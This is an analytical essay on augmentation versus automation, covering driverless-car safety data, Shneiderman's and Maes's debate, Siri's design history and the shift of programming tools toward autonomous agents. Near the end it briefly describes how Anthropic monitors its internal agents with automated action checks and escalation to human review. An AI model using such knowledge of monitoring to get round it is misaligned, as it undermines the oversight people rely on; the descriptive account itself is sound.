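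The engineering society SAE publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, in which the car can drive anywhere a person can. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, so they need no driver but work only in certain areas and conditions. John Leonard, an engineering professor at MIT, told Markoff in 2017 that Level 3 was "unsolvable" and that the idea of a human as a reliable backup was "a fallacy". This was too sweeping, because Mercedes-Benz later sold a Level 3 system for slow traffic on German highways. But slow traffic is the easiest case, since the car can stop if nobody responds.

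### Supervised driving at Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the company tells owners to supervise it constantly, so in principle it augments the driver rather than replaces them. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Florida, killing its driver. He had gone 36 minutes without his hands on the wheel and ignored seven warnings, according to e-flux's *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky*. The truck should have been visible for seven seconds, which might have been enough time for someone watching the road to react. The car didn't prompt him to take over because it hadn't recognized the truck, and a handover depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

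The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, found no fault with Tesla at first. The National Transportation Safety Board was more critical, calling the crash an example of what can happen when a company introduces automation "because we can", without adequate thought for the human (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). NHTSA later became more critical too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, and the following year the agency reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers had apparently played a part.

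These cases show how supervision fails, but not how often. Most of the crash reports that companies file for Level 2 systems involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Without comparable mileage data from similar roads, the reports can't establish whether Autopilot makes its drivers more or less safe.

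### Toyota's guardian angel

Markoff preferred the approach of Toyota, which he told Robohub wanted to design humans "in". In September 2015 the company announced that it would give Stanford and MIT $50 million for research on cars that keep a person in charge. It put Gill Pratt, who had run DARPA's robot contest, in charge of the work. Markoff described the idea to Bishop as "a little guardian angel" or a driving instructor that would let the person drive but would correct their mistakes.

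Toyota's plan deals with the handover problem by reversing the roles. The person always drives, and so stays in practice, while the computer watches, which it can do for years without getting bored. That makes it a better example of augmentation than Autopilot, where the computer drives and the person watches. But within a second or two, the guardian has to recognize an emergency, judge that the driver is about to respond wrongly and find a safer course. This takes much of the same technology as a driverless car. The guardian could also cause a crash by overriding a driver who was right.

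By 2020 Toyota was testing the system, called Guardian, on a course where a car suddenly emerged from a driveway. Simpler versions were already on sale. In an interview carried by WFDD (2015), Markoff said his new car could recognize pedestrians and cyclists. Automatic emergency braking of this kind is now common, but Toyota has not sold anything close to the full guardian that Markoff described. In 2025 it announced a preliminary agreement with Waymo to explore working together on vehicles, including self-driving cars for private owners.

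### Waymo's crash record

The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is by the company's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers.

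The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which published the results in July 2026 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Companies must report even trivial contact involving a self-driving car, whereas human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. So the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That left 22 percent of 736 reports from all companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

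Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the overall difference varied a lot by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

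Waymo's own figures are more recent and run to 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is very close to the IIHS result. They also show 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The injury crashes include those that somebody else caused:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
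|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Self-driving cars have avoided the most crashes at intersections, where Markoff expected them to have so much trouble. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

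These comparisons have limits. Waymo's figures cover city streets but not freeways, and the company adjusts the human injury rate upward because people fail to report about a third of such crashes. The IIHS study is independent but relies on Waymo for crash reports and mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types, and its results point the same way for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, this method can't show whether crashes are rarer overall.

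Deaths are still too few to compare separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. American drivers have roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's 271 million miles.

Some critics argue that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average car mostly shows that automatic braking works. If they were right, Toyota's approach might give nearly all the benefit while keeping the driver. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re came close to testing this with insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the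 newest cars with driver assistance, Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

The newest human-driven cars therefore had only about 14 percent fewer property claims than average and roughly 20 percent fewer injury claims. Driver assistance helped a little, but much less than removing the driver. This is the best available evidence comparing augmentation with replacement in cars, although Waymo took part in the study and the assistance in those cars was much less capable than what Toyota had in mind.

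### What people still do

Waymo's cars still depend on people. When it is unclear whether traffic cones close a lane, for example, a car can send a question to remote staff, who look at its camera images and answer or suggest a path. Waymo says the staff do not steer the car and that the car can reject their suggestions. Other workers clean and charge the cars, deal with passengers and police, and fetch vehicles that get stuck.

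A car that asks for this kind of help can usually slow down or stop while it waits, so nobody has to take over within five seconds, but it may block the street. When a power failure darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were able to treat the many affected intersections as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first. Waymo acknowledged that a backlog of these requests had delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Delays like this don't appear in crash statistics, which is one reason Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, warns that companies can use overall safety figures as public relations.

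### Two ways to measure control

In Markoff's distinction, the driver is either part of the car's system or outside it. Engineers have long used a finer, ten-level scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Because the scale has only one dimension, more automation always means less human control.

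Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who argued against autonomous software agents in a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes, thinks this is a mistake. His 2020 framework puts human control and automation on separate axes, so a design can have a lot of both.

One of his examples is a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a pump that proposes a dose for the patient to approve is at level 5, and one that sets the dose itself and explains only when asked is at level 8. Moving from one to the other takes away some of the patient's say. Shneiderman's two axes allow four designs:

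- A drip that delivers a fixed amount has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A machine that picks doses from sensor readings has more automation, but it can't sense how much pain the patient feels.
- A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation. It needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
- A pump with a trigger, which also uses sensors and machine learning to set a safe dose, has a lot of both. Staff at a hospital control center would monitor hundreds of these pumps.

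Shneiderman prefers designs that combine high automation with high human control, which a single scale from human control to full automation can't represent. He accepts full automation where people are too slow, as with airbags, and full human control where people enjoy the skill, as with playing the piano. He classifies the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated with inadequate human control, and hopes for safe cars with high levels of both by 2040. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he proposes "safety-first cars" with better collision avoidance and controls, along with highway management centers modeled on air traffic control.

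Shneiderman praises Markoff's account of the conflict between AI and IA as lucid, but compares continuing the conflict to arguing over "how many angels can fit on a pinhead". Markoff still used the conflict to explain Shneiderman's work in a profile published in May 2020, five years after the book. The profile, which ran on the front page of the *New York Times* business section and was reprinted in the NZ Herald, traces the conflict between human and computer control back to McCarthy's and Engelbart's laboratories. It presents Pratt's work at Toyota as an example of Shneiderman's approach. Shneiderman liked the article but thought it portrayed him as a critic of AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times* (2020).

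Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke, told Markoff that the two-dimensional model was not new. She thought the amount of collaboration should depend on how uncertain the system is and how much is at stake. She pointed out that nuclear reactors are highly automated because people often can't react fast enough to push in the control rods.

Waymo's record makes her objection much stronger. Shneiderman expected driving to need high human control because it is complex and full of special cases. But the cars with the best evidence of safety give their passengers no control over the driving. Returning control to people would bring back drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as the handover problem. More human control would probably cause more injuries, at least on mapped city streets.

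Shneiderman could answer in two ways. One is that people do control Waymo's cars, from outside the car. The company decides where the cars may drive, remote staff respond to their requests for guidance, and a regulator collects their crash reports. This resembles the control centers and independent oversight he recommends. The point is fair, but this arrangement moves control from the driver to a company, which most people would not call augmenting the driver.

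His other answer is that well-understood tasks can move toward full automation, as elevators did. But if a task counts as well understood once machines can do it safely, designers can't use the framework to decide in advance when to keep a person in control.

The elevator example also raises the question of what counts as control. Shneiderman considers elevators a good combination of automation and human control because riders choose a floor and can see their progress. A Waymo passenger chooses a destination, follows the route on a screen and can ask the car to pull over. That passenger already has appropriate control by the standard applied to elevators, but no control by the standard of someone who wants to drive.

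## Siri, the book's example of augmentation

Markoff counts Siri, the voice assistant that Apple added to the iPhone in 2011, as augmentation, largely because of who designed it. Boing Boing's piece on the book, *Artificial Intelligence, considered* (2015), says Siri's co-creator Tom Gruber started out in AI but gravitated toward IA. In a testimonial on Gruber's website, *About Tom Gruber*, Markoff recalls being struck in 2008 that Gruber was an AI researcher with a close connection to Engelbart's work. Markoff calls Siri an important example of what Gruber calls humanistic AI. In a TED talk, Gruber (2017) defined humanistic AI as AI that meets human needs "by collaborating and augmenting people".

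This is good evidence of what Gruber wanted to build, but weaker evidence of what Siri did. Siri was a simple agent from the start, because its founders designed it to run errands.

### From CALO to the iPhone

Siri grew out of a military project at SRI, where Engelbart had run his laboratory. In 2003 DARPA chose SRI to lead work on software to help commanders and their staffs manage information. SRI called the project CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, it cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Roush (2010), in *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple*, explains that DARPA had the team build an office assistant because offices were the one setting all the researchers knew, and because they could test it on themselves.

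According to a 2013 HuffPost history of Siri, when someone pulled out of a meeting, CALO could determine whether to cancel it based on each person's role. It could then find another time, send new invitations and book a room. It learned from its users as they worked, rather than only from a fixed set of data, but it was too unpolished for ordinary offices.

SRI was also studying why people used data services on their phones so little. Its researchers concluded that the services were too hard to use and built a simpler assistant. Dag Kittlaus, a manager at Motorola, failed to persuade his company to adopt it and joined SRI in 2007. He founded Siri with Gruber and Adam Cheyer, the engineer who had put CALO's pieces together. They released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Steve Jobs called three weeks later. Apple bought the company that spring for a reported $150 million to $250 million.

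Siri's technology came mostly from AI. Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer write in *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* that building assistants requires expertise in many AI fields, including reasoning, planning and scheduling. Their Active Ontologies system let developers build AI modules and coordinate them in a single program.

Engelbart influenced Siri's purpose. Cheyer had long conversations with him in SRI's cafeteria and kept a photograph of Engelbart on his desk. The founders also made applicants read *The Unfinished Revolution* by Michael Dertouzos of MIT, which argues that computers should serve people, and turned away those who disagreed with it.

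Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures, told Roush that Engelbart had meant "a different kind of augmentation than Siri", because Siri automated processes that Engelbart had never conceived of, though Winarsky thought the overall theme was the same. Engelbart also expected people to train hard and become more skilled, whereas Siri's founders wanted anyone to be able to use it just by talking.

### How Siri booked a table

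In 2010 Gruber demonstrated the app with a request for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office. HuffPost's history and Gruber's account on his website, *Intelligent UI*, explain how Siri handled requests like this:

1. The phone sent the recording to a server, which turned it into text. Siri matched the words to things in the world instead of parsing the grammar, so "Italian" became a type of cuisine. It then picked the most probable action.
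2. Siri filled in the details. Its model of a restaurant included an address, a cuisine, a price range and a rating. It took some of the missing information from the time, the user's location and the user's preferences, and could ask for the rest.
3. It called outside services and combined their results. Gruber's request drew on eight of them, including Yelp for reviews, Google Maps for distance and OpenTable for reservations.
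4. It showed the user a set of answers to browse, and could reserve a table without the user opening another app.

The user picked the goal and could still pick the restaurant, but Siri handled nearly everything in between. The founders called it a "do engine," unlike a search engine, which leaves people to read the results and act on them. If a user said "I'm drunk take me home," Siri could send a car.

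Engelbart expected a person to choose the steps and put them in order, but Siri took over that job for small errands. By Markoff's standard, Siri is therefore a weaker example of augmentation than Google's search engine, whose users read the results and decide for themselves.

It was also unclear whose interests Siri's choices would serve. In Weber's *Secrets of Siri*, a Computer History Museum article, an investor explains that Siri planned to earn commissions on completed sales. A hotel, for example, could pay far more for a booking than for an advertisement. This plan gave the company a reason to favor businesses that paid well, and a user who saw only a short list would struggle to notice. Nobody has shown that it distorted Siri's answers.

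Apple then made Siri less of an agent. The original app connected to 42 web services, but Apple cut off most of them and linked Siri to about a dozen of its own tools instead. Restaurant reservations did not return until 2012. Industry insiders told HuffPost that Apple's size slowed negotiations with outside services, and Apple also had to adapt Siri to many languages. The Siri that Markoff's readers knew in 2015 therefore fit his label better than the founders' version, but Apple apparently made these changes for commercial and practical reasons, not because it preferred augmentation. This is some evidence against the design claim.

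### The 1997 debate about agents

Researchers had already argued over whether software should act for people. At two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, who built software agents at MIT. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. The user points at objects on a screen, acts in small reversible steps and sees the result within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see and predict what a program does can take responsibility for the result.

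He also thought people would notice things that no one had programmed an agent to look for. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 cases from Maryland's juvenile justice department, with the offender's age on one axis and the days until a treatment decision on the other. His team first took some unexpected lines in the plot for a bug, but they turned out to be groups of young people arrested in the same drug raids.

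Maes answered that people had too much to keep track of, and that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen. Her agents learned a user's interests, took the initiative and kept running while the user did other things. One of them, Kasbah, traded secondhand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months. She compared delegation to hiring a mechanic. She wouldn't want to repair her engine even with a perfect interface for doing it, and she didn't mind never learning how.

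Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the debate's title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must understand them and be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting software that adapts out of sight as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman worried that talk of intelligent agents would lead people to blame computers for the mistakes of programmers and operators. Maes thought people should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software running on their behalf. She suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague then used it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures were blurred because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the center. Shneiderman divided the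 blame among himself, for not explaining this, the colleague and the manufacturer, and such blame is harder to divide when agents take more steps.

Maes avoided the hardest cases by working on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, did little harm. Her argument for delegation is convincing for those tasks, but it does not extend to an agent that spends money or sends messages.

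Shneiderman and Maes both underestimated speech. Shneiderman thought it would suit only special uses, partly because speaking a command takes up memory people need for the problem they are working on. Maes mostly agreed, and added that speech systems often didn't understand her accent. Siri made talking to a computer ordinary, although it also displayed its answers on a screen, as both would have advised.

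### When to act and when to ask

Eric Horvitz, who later convened the Asilomar panel, tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He thought the two camps' interests and methods had tended to diverge, which supports Markoff's historical claim, but he was already working to bring them together 16 years before the book appeared.

Horvitz's 12 principles recognize that a program often can't tell what its user wants. The program should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, act at a suitable time, ask the user when the answer matters and be easy to dismiss. If it is too uncertain to do the whole task, it should do less, but do it correctly.

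He tested the principles in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It had learned from about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability *p* that the user wanted this. The expected value of acting is then

*p* × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if unwanted)

LookOut could compare this with the expected values of asking and of waiting. Suppose the values, in points, are as follows:

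| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 |

Acting is worth 10*p* on average, asking is always worth 8, and waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*). So the program should wait when *p* is below 20 percent, ask when it is between 20 and 80 percent, and act when it is above 80 percent. If an unwanted action does real harm, say −30 points instead of 0, the program should act only when *p* is at least 95 percent.

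The values also change with the situation. Interrupting someone is worse when they are concentrating, and failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. LookOut let users adjust the values or set the thresholds themselves, and it left them to edit and save the appointments it drafted.

This is a more useful guide than a general preference for augmentation or autonomous AI, because it gives a reason to keep the person involved in some actions and not others. But someone has to supply the values, and a company that profits from completed transactions may give too little weight to mistakes. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

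### Assistants in 2026

Apple released a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, with its iOS 27 software in September 2026. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, the assistant can search a person's messages, email, notes and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen and act inside apps. Someone can ask it to move a meeting to Thursday or send the day's photos to a friend, and can put several tasks in one request. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) reports that the technology writer David Pogue tested it with 125 requests. Siri AI is much closer to the founders' do engine than the Siri of 2011 was.

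Siri still had faults in June, when Apple released the first test version. News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) found that it misunderstood some non-American accents, a problem Maes had complained about 29 years earlier.

In January, Apple announced a multi-year agreement to base its models, including those behind the new Siri, on Google's Gemini, though they run on Apple's devices and servers. Outside developers decide which of their apps' actions to offer through the App Intents framework, which Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) describes as the only way to connect an app to the new Siri. The design choice Markoff describes is therefore shared among Apple, Google and thousands of app developers.

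Siri's main rivals can also act for their users. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on their makers' own models, while Alexa+, which Amazon launched in 2025, used both Amazon's and Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google both said in 2025 that their agents would ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases. Apple lets developers require confirmation for an action, but since 2022 iPhone owners have been able to let Siri send messages without asking them to confirm. Amazon advertised less supervision as a benefit, giving an example in which Alexa+ would find someone to fix an oven, arrange the repair and report back when it was done.

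Asking the user to confirm a purchase but not a search follows Horvitz's reasoning, since a mistaken purchase does more harm. But a confirmation protects people only if they read it. Someone who has approved a hundred correct actions is likely to pay less attention to the next one, as happens with drivers supervising an automated car.

### What the label covers

The best argument for calling Siri augmentation is that the person still sets the goal. Delegation has also long been part of the augmentation tradition. In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both funded Engelbart, described a program called OLIVER that would handle minor matters on a person's behalf. They expected even secretaries to have one. Most people have never had a secretary, so an assistant that books restaurants for them gives them help they would otherwise go without.

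However, Kittlaus told HuffPost that the point of assistants was "so we don't have to think so much and work so hard". Engelbart wanted to help people think better about hard problems. The two aims are compatible if people spend the time they save on something more demanding, but nothing in Siri's design ensures this. The philosopher Evan Selinger warned in the same article that removing small obstacles could remove chances to stop and consider whether an action is right.

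Whether the user sets the goal is also too easy a test of augmentation. A driverless taxi, Markoff's example of replacement, would pass because the passenger chooses the destination. So would almost any agent that follows instructions, even if its user understands little about how it carries them out. The term "augmentation" would then exclude only systems that choose their own goals, which very few customers want.

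A stricter test, closer to what Shneiderman and Maes agreed on, is whether the user can follow the important choices and change them before they take effect. Siri passes when it shows several restaurants and waits for the user to choose, and fails when it picks one and books it. So Siri can augment the user or replace the user's judgment, depending on how it handles each request.

Even the stricter test applies only to the user. Weber points out that companies also want agents for customer support and human resources, jobs that people do now. Like e-discovery software, such an agent could augment the manager who directs it while replacing the employee who used to do the work.

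## Programming assistants that became agents

Programming tools moved from augmentation to delegation in about five years, often within the same product. In 2021 they suggested the rest of a line of code. By 2026 programmers were giving agents whole tasks and getting finished work back hours later. Software teams keep unusually good records of who wrote and approved each change, so it is easier to see what people stopped doing in programming than in most other jobs.

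### From one line to a finished task

A small bug shows how the programmer's role shrank. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a function meant to split text into sentences that counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as another sentence.

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI released as a preview in 2021, worked like the autocomplete on a phone. It predicted the next line or more from the code around the cursor, and the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion. This was augmentation on almost any definition, because someone fixing the sentence bug with Copilot still had to find the faulty code, work out why it failed, start writing the correction and test it.

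With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, the programmer could paste in the function, describe the bug and ask for a corrected version. The chatbot did some of the diagnosis as well as the typing, but the programmer still had to decide what to show it, put the answer in the right place and check whether it worked. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors.

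Agents could do those steps too. By early 2025 Cursor, a popular code editor, included an agent that could search a project, edit its files, run commands and fix its own mistakes, asking the user for details when needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a similar agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Running code made a big difference because an agent could test its first fix, find out that it had failed and try another. The programmer with the sentence bug now had to describe it, read the changes and decide whether to keep them.

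In 2026 agents began to work for hours and to pass parts of a job to other agents. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. The engineer supplied the problem and judged the answer, but did very little in between.

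METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was "at least" 16 hours. Its tests contain too few longer tasks to measure such models reliably, so the most recent values are uncertain. The measure also overstates what people can safely hand over, since a model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the 12-hour tasks and someone has to check its work to find the failures.

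### METR's trials

Becker and colleagues at METR tested whether the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers faster. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude models, though they were free not to use AI.

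The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent. Instead, AI increased the time by 19 percent. Afterward the developers still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. They could also underestimate their own speed. The developer with the sentence bug expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the developer to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

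The trial was small, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent one. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. They also knew their code very well, so an assistant may have had less to add than it would for a newcomer. But the result is strong evidence that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, and so about whether it augments them.

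METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time, the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

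METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably helped most. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured, but can't tell by how much.

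Developers also struggled to report how long a task had taken them when they delegated it to an agent, because they did unrelated things while they waited and some ran several agents at once. Timing people on a task is a good way to test a tool they use continuously, but it works much less well when they delegate the task and do something else in the meantime.

### Where the bottleneck moved

Company records avoid some of these problems because they count finished work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

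The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many, and the company labeled about 90 percent of all pull requests as written by AI.

AI accounted for only part of this increase. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, with a jump of about 12 percent when someone started using it and a larger gain that built up over months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending,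 so this is closer to a best case than a typical one.

Developers can inflate their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the researchers found little sign of this. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI use raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This may help explain METR's first result, since its developers worked on large, mature projects.

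The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and approved about half without comment, the same as before.

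Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. But such measures can miss defects that take months to appear, or code that nobody understands well enough to repair. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

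Review is a bottleneck elsewhere too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised the firms' software output. When firms adopted agents, engineers delegated the writing of code, but someone still had to decide whether to accept it. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

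### Anthropic's figures on itself

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much of its own work it delegates to Claude. The figures are self-reported and advertise a product the company sells.

In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing puts Claude's share of contributions to the code above 90 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research doubted in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that this had happened even at Anthropic. If the prospectus is right,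 the company reached 90 percent about a year later than he had predicted.

The amount of code is a poor guide to how much more engineers achieve. Anthropic said its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the following quarter, the prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times. Unless output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months, the two figures measure different things. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and nobody outside the company has verified its figure.

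Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above.

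None of the work was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26 percent figure would be too high if the model exaggerated Claude's part. It also depends on distinguishing close direction from supervision, which is hard to do from written records.

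Human supervision can be fairly limited at this scale, with software doing most of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment. A monitoring program checks each action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second program flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Employees also see the results of the tasks they set, so human supervision goes beyond those 50 transcripts.

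### How much faster the research goes

A company could delegate a quarter of its research without doing research much faster. Staff opinion is weak evidence of a speedup. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

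Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect from the volume of code. He argued that eight times as much code implies that researchers accomplish more than twice as much, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree.

METR then studied Anthropic's pace directly between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with access to staff and unreleased results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. On these figures, using AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling, though the range doesn't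 rule one out.

This is better evidence than the code counts, but outsiders can't fully check it. The published report omits most of the evidence METR thought most useful, because Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information. METR also warned that the index relies on tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal votes, some employees had estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times.

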